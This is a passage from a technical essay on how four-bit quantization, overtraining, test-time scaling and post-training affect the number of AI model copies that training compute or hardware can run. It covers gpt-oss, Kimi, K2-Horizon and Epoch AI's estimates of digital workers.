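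Most parameters are much smaller than 0.5, so the software divides them into blocks and stores a shared scale for each block. Suppose the largest parameter in a block is 0.375. With a scale of 0.0625, that parameter is stored as exactly 6. A parameter of 0.10 is rounded to 1.5, which represents 0.094, and a parameter of 0.01 is rounded to zero. A single unusually large parameter forces a larger scale on its whole block, so the other parameters in the block are stored less precisely.

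Four-bit formats differ mainly in block size, the number of parameters that share a scale. In MXFP4, 32 parameters share an 8-bit scale, according to *QATFactory* (2026), so each parameter takes 4.25 bits on average. Nvidia's NVFP4 uses blocks of 16 and takes about 4.5 bits per parameter. INT4 uses 16 evenly spaced whole numbers instead of FP4's unevenly spaced values.

### Rounding after training and training for rounding

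The simplest way to quantize a model is to round its parameters after training. This takes little compute, but the model hasn't been trained to adjust to the rounding errors. Quantization-aware training rounds the parameters at every training step, so the model learns to predict text with rounded parameters.

*DeepSeek-V4* describes how this works. During post-training, DeepSeek's software keeps a 32-bit master copy of each expert parameter, rounds it to four bits, and converts the result to eight bits for the calculation, which loses no further precision. It then calculates an update for the rounded parameter and applies it to the master copy, as if no rounding had happened. This doesn't reduce the compute needed for training, because the arithmetic still runs in eight bits. But when the model writes its own answers during reinforcement learning, the chips use the actual four-bit parameters,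 which makes generating those answers faster.

A developer can go further and do the training arithmetic itself in four bits, which makes training cheaper too. The effect on copies per training run is described below.

### Which limit fewer bits relieve

Halving the bits per parameter halves the memory that the parameters occupy and the data that chips must move to read them. On a chip with circuits for the shorter format, it can also double the number of multiplications per second.

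Chips multiply parameters by activations, the intermediate values that flow through the model. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scaling Laws for Precision* that modern chips need both in the same format, so using four-bit parameters with 16-bit activations saves memory and data movement but doesn't speed up the arithmetic. Even when both are in the shorter format, halving the number of bits usually speeds up the arithmetic by less than a factor of two because of overheads.

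Arithmetic is usually the main limit on how fast a server reads prompts, and data movement is usually the main limit on how fast it writes, as in DeepSeek's service. The chips mostly move parameters when there are few sessions, but mostly move stored records of earlier text when sessions are many or long. Quantizing the parameters does not shrink those records.

For DeepSeek-V3, four-bit parameters would speed up writing less when more sessions run at once. With 100 simultaneous sessions in total, the chips would read about 6.4 billion parameters per token written, or 6.4 gigabytes in eight bits. At the service's average context of about 5,000 tokens, they would also read 0.35 gigabytes of records in 16 bits. Four-bit parameters would cut the total from 6.75 to 3.55 gigabytes, so the chips would write 1.9 times as fast if data movement were the only limit. With the 88 sessions per chip that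 DeepSeek actually ran, the total would fall only from 0.60 to 0.475 gigabytes, making writing 1.26 times as fast. Storing the records in eight bits as well would cut the total to 0.30 gigabytes and make writing twice as fast.

### gpt-oss: a large model on one chip

OpenAI released two sparse models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. The larger has 116.8 billion parameters, of which 5.1 billion are active, and the smaller has 20.9 billion, of which 3.6 billion are active. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI post-trained both with the expert parameters in MXFP4.

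The published files for the two gpt-oss models take about 65 and 14 gigabytes. The 65 gigabytes consist of 61 for the larger model's 114.7 billion expert parameters, at 4.25 bits each, and 4 for its other 2.1 billion parameters, at 16 bits each. Entirely in 16 bits, the larger model would take 234 gigabytes and need at least three 80-gigabyte chips just to hold its weights. In MXFP4 it fits on one, and the smaller model runs on systems with 16 gigabytes of memory.

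OpenAI's model card describes the benefit of four-bit precision as lower memory use and gives no figure for speed. OpenAI names Nvidia's H100 as one chip for the larger model, but the H100 has no FP4 arithmetic. It must convert the parameters to a longer format before multiplying, so it moves less data but does no less arithmetic per token.

The effect of the rounding on quality is unknown. OpenAI's *gpt-oss* documentation states that the company ran all its evaluations in MXFP4, so its scores include no comparison with a 16-bit version. OpenAI also did not publish an exact number of training tokens, so the number of copies per training run can't be calculated. On hardware that delivers 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, the usual formula gives 9.7 million copies of the larger model and 13.9 million of the smaller.

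### Kimi K2 Thinking: four bits for long reasoning

Moonshot released K2 Thinking in November 2025 and built it by further training Kimi K2. Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, and Moonshot pre-trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to *Kimi K2* (2025). K2 Thinking reasons at length and can make 200 to 300 tool calls in a row without help.

Moonshot AI's *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking* reports that quantization often causes large drops in the performance of reasoning models because their outputs are long. Presumably, an early error affects everything that follows. Moonshot therefore used quantization-aware training during post-training. According to the survey *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026), Moonshot put only the routed experts in INT4, with blocks of 32 parameters, and kept attention, the router and the shared experts in 16 bits.

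The software developer Simon Willison noted in *Kimi K2 Thinking* that the new model's files take 594 gigabytes, compared with 1.03 terabytes for Kimi K2. The older files hold about one byte per parameter, so this 42 percent reduction reflects a move from eight bits to four. The size did not fall by half partly because Moonshot left some parts in 16 bits. The model now fits in the 640 gigabytes of memory on an eight-chip H100 server, leaving only 46 gigabytes for sessions.

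Moonshot reports that four-bit precision roughly doubles generation speed. NVIDIA's *Kimi K2 Thinking* (2025) adds that this is in low-latency mode, where each chip serves few sessions so that answers arrive quickly. The gain is close to the factor of 1.9 calculated above for a lightly loaded system. A busy data centre should gain less, because Moonshot quantized only the parameters, which does not speed up the arithmetic.

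Moonshot calls the speed-up lossless, but it reported all its benchmark results in INT4. As with gpt-oss, the scores show that a four-bit model can be very good, but not how much better it would have been with more bits.

### Measured losses in 2026

Moonshot continued this approach in July 2026 with a larger model. *Kimi K3* (Moonshot AI, 2026) describes 2.8 trillion parameters in MXFP4 with eight-bit activations. Moonshot began quantization-aware training at the start of fine-tuning. NVIDIA (2026) converted the model to its own format and ran the result, about 1.6 terabytes, on a single server with eight B300 chips. All six test scores stayed within a point of the original's, but the original was already in four bits, so this comparison also doesn't show how much quality is lost in going from 16 bits to four.

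The newest release has the comparison that the others lack. *K2-Horizon* (2026), published in November by the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes six open models that are unrelated to Moonshot's. The largest has 375 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active. Its developers rounded the routed experts, which hold 97 percent of the parameters, after training:

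| Version | Size of the parameters | Average score on seven tests |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 758 GB | 91.7% |
| Experts in 8 bits | 391 GB | 91.8% |
| Experts in 4 bits (NVFP4) | 230 GB | 91.2% |

Most of the small loss in four bits came from the activations. On three of the tests, the average fell by 0.74 points with four-bit parameters and activations, but by 0.07 points with four-bit parameters and eight-bit activations. The developers still released the version with four-bit activations, because Nvidia's Blackwell chips multiply in four bits only when both numbers are four-bit. These are single runs, and differences of a few tenths of a point could be chance.

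A quantized model could also keep its score by reasoning for longer, which would use up part of the saving. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports both accuracy and tokens per task for Nemotron 3.5 Super. Over 13 measures, the NVFP4 version scored 0.15 points lower on average than the 16-bit one. The largest drop was on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, from 24.4 to 22.1 percent. Tokens per task changed by between −10 and +9 percent, with no general increase, so a quantized copy finishes about as many tasks per million tokens as a 16-bit one.

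The table compares these releases. As in the earlier tables, the last column counts FLOP as if all formats ran at the same speed.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Format of the experts | Size of the parameters | Copies on 10¹⁸ FLOP per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 20.9 billion | 3.6 billion | MXFP4 | 14 GB | 13.9 million |
| gpt-oss-120b | 116.8 billion | 5.1 billion | MXFP4 | 65 GB | 9.7 million |
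| K2-Horizon 375B | 375 billion | 23 billion | NVFP4 | 230 GB | 2.1 million |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1 trillion | 32 billion | INT4 | 594 GB | 1.6 million |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | MXFP4 | 1.6 TB (Nvidia's version) | 480,000 |

### The effect on the two measures of copies

The next table assumes that a chip's speed doubles each time the number of bits is halved, and that arithmetic is the only limit. It uses Kimi K2's active parameters and training tokens, on chips that deliver 10¹⁸ FLOP per second in 16 bits, 2 × 10¹⁸ in 8 bits and 4 × 10¹⁸ in 4 bits. The formats are hypothetical and do not describe how Moonshot trained the model.

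| Training format | Serving format | Copies for a year on the chip time used for training | Copies on the same chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 16-bit | 147,000 | 1.6 million |
| 8-bit | 8-bit | 147,000 | 3.1 million |
| 16-bit | 4-bit | 590,000 | 6.3 million |
| 8-bit | 4-bit | 295,000 | 6.3 million |
| 4-bit | 4-bit | 147,000 | 6.3 million |

Copies per training run rise only when the model runs in fewer bits than it trained in. A developer that also trains in four bits still gets 3D, because training takes less chip time too. Copies per unit of compute, however, depend only on the serving format, so a forecast that starts from hardware, as Epoch AI's counts do, needs to state which format it assumes.

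K2 Thinking's INT4 parameters save no arithmetic, so its gain depends on data movement. If data movement were the only limit and the factors of 1.26 and 1.9 from DeepSeek-V3 carried over, a training run in eight bits would support about 190,000 to 280,000 copies for a year instead of 147,000. Both higher estimates are upper limits.

Long contexts reduce the gain further. On a server with 640 gigabytes of chip memory, the 375-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model leaves about 250 gigabytes for sessions when stored in eight bits and 410 when stored in four. Each token of context takes about a quarter of a megabyte, so an agent with 128,000 tokens of context needs 32 gigabytes. The server can hold seven such agents with the eight-bit version and twelve with the four-bit one. At the model's limit of 512,000 tokens, a single session would read 131 gigabytes of context records for each token written,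 compared with 50 gigabytes of parameters in 16 bits. Even eliminating the parameter reads would cut the total by only 28 percent. K2-Horizon's quantized versions compress only the parameters, though its developers are also working on compressing the records.

### Overtrained models lose more from rounding

Kumar and colleagues studied how the damage from rounding depends on training. They trained 465 models with 30 to 220 million parameters, at precisions from 3 to 16 bits. Each model trained on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens, or up to about 1,000 tokens per parameter. They then rounded each trained model to several formats with fewer bits and measured how much the loss rose. They checked their predictions on models with up to 1.7 billion parameters.

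For models trained in 16 bits, the rise in loss followed this formula:

loss added by rounding = C × (D^a ÷ N^b) × e^(−P/c)

D is the number of training tokens, N the number of parameters and P the number of bits after rounding, while C, a, b and c are fitted constants. The fitted values of a and b are close, so the damage depends roughly on tokens per parameter. It also grows exponentially as the number of bits falls. For the most heavily overtrained models, training on more text kept improving the original model but made the rounded version worse. Kumar and colleagues suggest that longer training packs more information into each parameter, so the same rounding error destroys more of it. Springer and colleagues saw a similar fragility when they added random noise to finished models.

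K2-Horizon offers a check on models of practical size, because its developers trained four of the six on the same 22 trillion tokens. They rounded the models to Q4_K_M, a format for personal computers that takes between four and five bits per parameter:

| Model | Training tokens per parameter | Score in 16 bits | Score in Q4_K_M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32B | 680 | 84.7% | 85.4% |
| 7B | 3,200 | 79.4% | 77.3% |
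| 3.7B | 5,800 | 73.2% | 66.3% |
| 0.9B (trained on 5 trillion tokens) | 5,700 | 58.8% | 53.5% |

The loss rises with tokens per parameter, as Kumar and colleagues predict. Model size alone explains the results less well, because the 0.9B model is a quarter of the size of the 3.7B model but lost slightly less, and the two have almost the same number of tokens per parameter. These are single results, though, and a five-point difference between them would not settle the matter.

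The savings from overtraining and quantization therefore do not simply multiply. Llama 3 8B takes 8.75 times less arithmetic per token than Chinchilla, and rounding from 16 bits to 4 cuts the size of a model's parameters about fourfold. Together these would save 35 times the memory only if rounding hurt both models equally. Rounding should hurt Llama more, because it has 1,900 training tokens per parameter and Chinchilla has 20.

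The K2-Horizon scores allow a rough estimate of the discount. Rounding erased about half of the 3.7B model's lead over the 0.9B model. If scores rise evenly with each doubling in size, the rounded 3.7B model performs like a 16-bit model with about 1.9 billion parameters. That 16-bit model would need half the memory of the original 3.7B model, while the rounded model needs a little over a quarter. Rounding therefore reduces memory by a factor of more than three for the same model, but by less than two at equal quality. The discount would be much smaller at Llama 3 8B's ratio, which lies between those of the 32B and 7B models.

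### Whether training for low precision removes the conflict

The formula above applies to models trained in 16 bits. Kumar and colleagues found that models trained in lower precision lose less when rounded later, and by their definition a model that trained in its serving format loses nothing at that point. The cost moves into training, where shorter parameters make the model behave as if it had fewer of them:

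effective parameters = N × (1 − e^(−P/c))

Here c is another fitted constant, and low-precision activations and stored records each add a similar factor. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) also treats the harm from low precision as a loss of effective size, using models with 0.8 to 3.9 billion parameters.

In this version, the added loss does not grow with the amount of training text, which removes the worst of the conflict with overtraining. But it is still larger for overtrained models, because more of their remaining loss comes from their small size. By the Chinchilla formula, losing 10 percent of a model's effective parameters raises that part of its loss by 3.6 percent. That would add 0.007 to Llama 3 8B's loss (3.6 percent of 0.191) and 0.003 to Chinchilla's (3.6 percent of 0.092).

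Kumar and colleagues concluded that 7 to 8 bits is the best precision for pre-training, and that training in 4 bits would need disproportionately larger models. Nvidia has since pre-trained large models in four bits with a much smaller penalty. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports a test in which versions of the model saved after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens were switched to 16 bits and trained for another 74 billion tokens. Over the first 5 billion of these, their loss was only 0.27, 0.28 and 0.25 percent lower than with continued four-bit training. The gap did not widen as training went on, as one would hope if low-precision training avoids the problem with rounding a model after training. Nvidia kept the last 16 of the model's 108 layers, among other parts, in higher precision.

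Other developers have found ways to make four-bit training more stable. At the chipmaker AMD, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b's design from scratch, as reported in *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4*. They describe how a parameter near the boundary between two four-bit values can flip back and forth while its master copy barely moves. Every 200 steps, their software resets the master copy to the rounded value wherever the rounded value has travelled more than four times as far as the master copy. Four-bit training took 20 percent more steps than 16-bit training to reach the target loss without these resets, and 5 percent more with them. Rahimifar, Darabi and colleagues (2026), in *Stable FP4 Training via Transposition-Invariant Block Quantization*, kept the loss of quality below 1.3 percent on models of up to 30 billion parameters. Both teams simulated the four-bit arithmetic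 in software, so they measured quality but not speed.

None of these runs tests a small model at thousands of tokens per parameter. Wang and colleagues trained on about 2 billion tokens, fewer than the model has active parameters. Rahimifar and colleagues reached 100 tokens per parameter, and Nemotron 3 Ultra is far too large to resemble Llama 3 8B. Four-bit training may also bring on some effects of long training sooner. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that a smaller model trained on 1 trillion tokens in NVFP4 had about three times as many zeros in its gradients, which the training algorithm uses to update each parameter, as the same model trained in 16 bits. The 16-bit model reached a similar number only after about 10 trillion tokens. Nvidia still saw stable training up to 25 trillion tokens.

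Sparse models largely avoid the conflict between overtraining and four-bit serving, because the loss from rounding seems to depend on tokens per total parameter, including idle ones. K2-Horizon's fourth model trained on the same 22 trillion tokens has 36 billion parameters, fewer than 5 billion of them active. That is about 4,700 tokens per active parameter but only 600 per total parameter, and the model lost nothing in Q4_K_M. DeepSeek's V4-Flash has about 2,500 tokens per active parameter but only 113 per total parameter. A developer with enough memory for the idle parameters can therefore overtrain the active ones and still serve the model in four bits, but someone who needs a small dense model for a laptop has to give up part of one saving to get the other.

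## The train-to-test experiments: models that think longer or try many times

A smaller model increases the work a data centre can do only if it doesn't need correspondingly more tokens to finish each task. For a model with N active parameters, the arithmetic behind one finished task is

compute per task = 2N × tokens per try × number of tries

Dividing the training compute, 6ND, by this gives the number of tasks that the same compute could finish:

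tasks per training run = 3D ÷ (tokens per try × number of tries)

Overtraining raises 3D, but it can also raise the number of tokens each task takes. If a model is a tenth of the size, ten times as many copies fit on the same hardware. But if each copy also needs ten times as many tokens per task, the copies together finish no more tasks than before.

### Longer reasoning and repeated tries

A reasoning model writes a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) compares a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning raised its accuracy from 53.0 to 77.1 percent and its average output from 1,943 to 8,728 tokens. The same hardware runs as many copies either way, but with reasoning on, each copy answers less than a quarter as many questions. Each correct answer then takes about three times as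 much compute.

Repeated sampling means asking a model the same question several times and keeping a correct answer if any try produces one. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, the chance of at least one success in k independent tries is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a large model solves a problem 20 percent of the time, and a model a tenth of its size solves it 5 percent of the time. Ten tries by the small model take the same compute as one by the large model, and at least one of the ten succeeds 40 percent of the time. On a harder problem, the large model might succeed 2 percent of the time and the small model 0.1 percent. Ten tries by the small model then produce a success only 1 percent of the time, so the large model is the better use of the compute.

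### One plan for training and answering

The Chinchilla rule assumes that a model answers once. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) asked how developers should train a model that will try many times. They set one budget for training, 6ND, and another for answering each question, 2Nk, so a smaller model can make more tries within the same answering budget. Sardana and colleagues had also included the compute needed to answer questions, but only for models that answer once.

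Roberts and colleagues added a term for the number of tries to the Chinchilla loss formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

Here the loss measures how unlikely the model is to get a question right in k tries, and G and γ are fitted constants. With a fixed answering budget C, k equals C ÷ 2N, so the last term becomes G × (2N/C)^γ, which grows with model size. Extra parameters improve each try but reduce the number of tries, so the best model is smaller than under the Chinchilla rule.

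A second version of the formula predicts accuracy directly, so it has to allow for some questions being harder than others. Suppose a model solves one question 20 percent of the time and another never, which averages 10 percent. With ten tries at each question, its average chance of getting at least one correct answer is 45 percent. If it solved both questions 10 percent of the time, that chance would be 65 percent. Roberts and colleagues therefore modelled the spread of difficulty as well as the average.

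They fitted both versions to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters, trained on about 50 million to 120 billion tokens of web text. An earlier study had trained 85 of these, and the team trained the other 21 on far more text per parameter to see whether the predictions held for heavily overtrained models. When fitted only to the 85 older models, the loss version predicted the new models' results with an average error of 2.8 percent, and the accuracy version with 8.4 percent. Both versions predicted somewhat better performance than the new models achieved.

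The next table compares model sizes under the study's largest training budget, 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and an answering budget of 2 × 10⁹ FLOP per question. The figures follow from the two budget formulas, with each try counted as one token.

| Model size | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Tries per question | Questions the training compute could answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 million | 115 billion | 3,100 | 27 | 12.8 billion |
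| 149 million | 29 billion | 190 | 6.7 | 12.8 billion |
| 455 million | 9.4 billion | 21 | 2.2 | 12.8 billion |
| 901 million | 4.7 billion | 5 | 1.1 | 12.8 billion |

The last column is the same in every row because both budgets are fixed. The training compute could generate 24 times as many tokens with the smallest model as with the largest, but the smallest model also uses 24 times as many tries per question. Overtraining improves the answers here without increasing their number.

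The improvement was large on some tasks. At these budgets, the best overtrained model beat the one Roberts and colleagues call Chinchilla-optimal on all eight:

| Task | Best overtrained model | Chinchilla-optimal model |
|---|---|---|
| Simple arithmetic reasoning | 57.9% (37M) | 18.4% (901M) |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 49.9% (37M) | 27.3% (455M) |
| Simple knowledge | 14.6% (84M) | 5.8% (901M) |
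| Everyday cause and effect | 8.1% (37M) | 1.4% (901M) |
| Spatial reasoning | 6.0% (37M) | 1.1% (901M) |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 1.4% (37M) | 0.3% (901M) |
| SciQ (science) | 1.2% (37M) | 0.22% (611M) |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 0.14% (149M) | 0.07% (611M) |

After fine-tuning on the three science tasks, the overtrained models still performed better, although the best amount of overtraining fell somewhat. That fits Springer and colleagues' finding that overtrained models are harder to fine-tune.

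Roberts and colleagues extrapolated to larger budgets of 10²⁵ FLOP for training and 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per question, enough for one pass through Chinchilla. In a talk published as Snorkel AI's *Train-to-Test (T²) Scaling Laws* (2026), Roberts compared the forecast with LFM2.5-350M, a 350-million-parameter model that Liquid AI trained on 28 trillion tokens. Its 80,000 tokens per parameter are close to the forecast. Under the Chinchilla rule, the same compute would have trained a model of about 22 billion parameters. That compute could run 266,000 copies of the small model for a year, or 4,200 copies of the larger one. But with 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per question, the small model would make 200 tries at each question and the larger one about three, which cancels the 63-fold difference in copies.

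The best model size does not keep shrinking as the answering budget grows. A larger budget shrinks the last term of the loss formula, which should push the best size back up slightly. In the paper's results for separate tasks, the recommended overtraining changed little across answering budgets.

### Limits of the tasks

Roberts and colleagues used the probability that each small model gave to the correct answer to calculate its chance of at least one success in 27 tries, rather than drawing 27 answers. All the tasks have short answers with a single correct wording, and the team chose them to be easy enough for models with under a billion parameters. The ARC-Easy scores are still far below the 25 percent that guessing among four options would give, because the test measures the chance of writing out the right answer rather than picking it from the options.

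The calculation also assumes that someone can recognise a correct answer. That is realistic where software can check the work. In *LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026), for example, agents write proofs that programs for graphics chips are correct, and the proof checker Lean rejects faulty proofs. Where no checker exists, extra tries can add almost nothing. *InfoOrgBench* (2026) tests how well agents organise scattered information. Combining three runs of GPT-5.6 Terra used three times the tokens but changed the average score by only −0.2 points with consensus and +0.5 points with majority vote. Picking the best run added 4.5 points, but this required the answer key, which users don't have.

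Voting worked much better for DeepSeek's 7B student on contest mathematics, where each answer is a single number, so correct tries match exactly.

The answering budget is also calculated as if every model wrote the same amount per try, but small reasoning models often write more. If the 37-million-parameter model wrote 4.4 times as much per try, the same compute would cover six tries instead of 27.

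### Smaller training runs and longer answers

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, has proposed an international ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers might get around such a limit by having models reason for longer. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), a MIRI fellowship project, tested this by comparing published test results of models trained with different amounts of compute.

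Models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 output tokens to reach 70 percent on GPQA Diamond, the hardest set of the doctoral-level science questions. Models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million. Both are totals for the whole test. Ruiloba Portilla gives the gap as 1.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of 25, but the two counts differ by a factor of 14.4, or 1.16 orders of magnitude. (Ord's rule of thumb for Forethought, which values ten times as much inference at 0.7 orders of magnitude of pre-training, does imply 1.4.)

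How much compute the longer answers take depends on how much smaller the models with less training are. Here are two possibilities, each relative to the models with ten times the training compute:

| Models with a tenth of the training compute | Compute per token | Compute to reach 70% | Copies per training run | Completed tests per training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the size, same amount of training text | 1/10 | 1.4 times | Same | 1/14 |
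| Sized by the Chinchilla rule | 1/3.2 | 4.5 times | 1/3.2 | 1/45 |

In both cases, the models with less training need more compute to reach the same score, even though they use less compute per token. They would have to be 14.4 times smaller to reach that score with the same compute as the models with more training.

These ratios are rough. Each group of models spans a factor of 3.2 in training compute, so the true gap could be anywhere from 3-fold to 30-fold. The compute of most closed models is also an estimate. The groups mix models of different ages, and newer models tend to score higher with the same number of tokens. In every period Ruiloba Portilla examined, scores levelled off beyond some number of tokens, so a model with too little training may never reach the target.

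OpenAI released its two gpt-oss models on the same day, so comparing them avoids the problem of age. The larger took about nine times as much training compute, by Epoch AI's estimates, but only 1.4 times as much arithmetic per token. It scored higher on every benchmark at every number of tokens. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it gained about five times as much as the smaller model from the same proportional increase in tokens, but on tau2-bench, which tests customer service agents, the smaller model gained more.

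A model that needs less computation per token can still get through fewer problems on the same hardware if it writes longer answers. *OckBench* (Du, Kang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark since updated with models from 2026, counts every token that models write on 200 problems in mathematics, programming and science. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B averaged 116,200 tokens per problem and solved 21.5 percent. The sparse Qwen3.5-397B, with 17 billion active parameters, averaged 26,200 and solved 67.5 percent. Nearly twice as many copies of the 9B model fit on the same hardware, but together they would get through only 43 percent as many problems as the copies of the larger model, and solve about a seventh as many.

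The same benchmark also includes a case where the smaller model did better. On its mathematics problems, DeepSeek's V4-Flash wrote 111,200 tokens on average and the larger V4-Pro wrote 87,900. But Pro does 3.8 times as much arithmetic per token, so it used three times as much compute per problem, and its overall accuracy was slightly lower.

Du and colleagues chose problems on which models differed most in length, so both comparisons probably overstate the typical differences in tokens.

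For closed models, forecasters often use the price per token as a guide to running cost, which has the same weakness. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (2026) compares eight reasoning models on 12 kinds of task. In 32 percent of the comparisons, the model with the lower listed price cost more in total, by up to 28 times. A model that uses fewer tokens can also cost more. In *MKA* (2026), a test of professional tasks, GPT-6 Astra used about a third as many tokens per task as Gemini 4 Carbon but cost slightly more, $6.03 against $5.63.

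### Heavy post-training on a smaller model

Developers can also improve a model through post-training without making it larger. OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New reinforcement-learning methods for reasoning then let developers match a model's performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, GPT-4.5 takes $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training, while an equally good model that uses the new methods takes $20 million and $2 million.

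Epoch AI argues that OpenAI did not apply the methods to a model of GPT-4.5's size because it faced strong competition and lacked time, suitable training tasks and computing power for experiments. Reinforcement learning also takes more compute when the model attempting the tasks is larger.

The next table converts these budgets into numbers of copies, assuming the Chinchilla rule sets the size of each model. The last row shows a hypothetical developer that uses the whole saving for more post-training. All values are relative to the first row.

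| Pre-training | Post-training | Compute per token | Copies per training run | Copies on the same chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | $2 million | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $20 million | $2 million | 0.32 | 0.34 | 3.2 |
| $20 million | $182 million | 0.32 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

From the second row to the third, the compute per token stays the same, but the training run supports nine times as many copies because the developer has more chip time to reassign once training ends.

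The real difference in running cost may have been larger. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. According to *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on the model, OpenAI charged 15 times as much for GPT-4.5's input tokens as for GPT-4o's, and 10 times as much for output tokens. If running costs differed tenfold, even the $22 million training run would support slightly more copies than the $202 million one.

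Other developers have since taken post-training much further. Cursor, which makes programming software, built its Composer 2.5 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend* (Creeta, May 2026) reports that about 85 percent of the model's total compute went into Cursor's own additional training. The total was therefore almost seven times what the base model had taken, and that compute could run almost seven times as many copies, although the number that fit in a given data centre did not change.

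This approach may not keep models small for long. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to need more training compute than GPT-4.5, because post-training would soon use such a large share that tripling post-training compute would nearly triple the total. Cursor is now training a much larger model from scratch, with ten times the total compute.

### Copies counted by finished work

The two measures of copies rank DeepSeek's V4 models in opposite orders on the number of problems finished. V4-Flash finishes three times as many OckBench mathematics problems as V4-Pro on the same hardware. But their pre-training runs support almost the same number of copies, and Flash uses 27 percent more tokens per problem, so the copies supported by Flash's run could finish only about three quarters as many problems as those supported by Pro's.

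Reinforcement learning raises training compute and often makes answers longer. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees with Ord that reinforcement learning makes new tasks possible largely by teaching models to use longer outputs productively. If the extra post-training in the hypothetical case above also made answers ten times longer, the training run would support 3.2 times as many copies as the large model's run, but together those copies would finish only a third as many tasks. This could still be worthwhile if the longer answers solved problems that the shorter ones could not.

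Models also need fewer tokens over time to reach a given level of performance. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27 percent in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level falls by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 each year, though it warns that very small models may be unable to reach some levels.

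Claude Opus 4.7 wrote an average of 7,500 tokens per OckBench problem and scored 83.0 percent, while Opus 4.6 wrote 28,600 and scored 84.5 percent. Anthropic has not disclosed whether the two models use the same compute per token. If they do, replacing Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.7 would leave the number of copies unchanged and let each copy finish almost four times as many problems a day.

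## Epoch AI's counts of digital workers and agents

Researchers at Epoch AI have twice estimated the number of AI copies from the supply of chips instead of from training runs. In October 2025 they estimated that OpenAI had enough hardware for about 7 million "digital workers". A year later they estimated that the chips made from 2025 through 2027 could run tens to hundreds of millions of AI agents on the strongest models, or about 1.9 billion on DeepSeek V4-Pro. Both calculations multiply the amount of hardware by the number of copies that each unit of compute can run, so the amount of training text matters only if it changes the size of the model that developers serve.

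### From OpenAI's chips to tokens per day

The first estimate covers only tasks that AI can already do. Working from press reports, Epoch AI put OpenAI's total computing power at about 1.1 million H100 equivalents, with a likely range of 0.8 to 1.4 million. (The H100 is the Nvidia chip that was the industry's standard in 2023 and 2024.) About 44 percent of this, or some 480,000 H100 equivalents, ran models for users, and the rest was used for training and experiments.

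An H100's rated speed in eight-bit arithmetic is about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so 480,000 of them could in theory do 8.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP a day. Epoch AI assumed that real services reach 5 to 30 percent of peak speed, based partly on its own estimates for Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-R1, which gives around 10²⁵ FLOP a day. It also assumed that OpenAI uses four-bit arithmetic on chips that support it and eight-bit on the others, so a forecaster who multiplied the daily figure by a further gain from four-bit serving would count much of that gain twice.

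A later estimate supports the hardware figure. In September 2026, Epoch AI used OpenAI's disclosures about electrical power to estimate that the company had 386,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Growth at a constant percentage rate between those dates gives about 1.2 million in early October 2025. By the end of 2025, the method that gave 7 million workers would have given about 11 million.

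OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-5, so Epoch AI guessed that it has 50 to 300 billion active parameters. At 2 FLOP per active parameter, each token takes 100 to 600 billion FLOP, so 10²⁵ FLOP a day is enough for 17 to 100 trillion tokens.

Epoch AI also estimated daily tokens from usage. ChatGPT users sent 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, 5.8 times as many as a year earlier, which suggests around 4 billion a day by September. At an average of 4,000 tokens per message, that is 16 trillion tokens a day. Use of OpenAI's API might add a quarter, bringing the total to 20 trillion. A mixture of the two approaches gave a median of 19 trillion tokens a day. The order of magnitude is plausible, since Google's models reportedly processed 980 trillion tokens in July 2025, or about 32 trillion a day.

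The two approaches also give a rough check on the size of GPT-5. If users generated 20 trillion tokens a day, a model with 50 billion active parameters would have needed 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day, about 2 percent of what the chips could do at their rated eight-bit speed. A model with 300 billion would have needed 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 14 percent. Epoch AI expected at least 5 percent, so the usage figures fit a large model better than a small one, unless many of the chips were idle.

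### Tokens in a human working day

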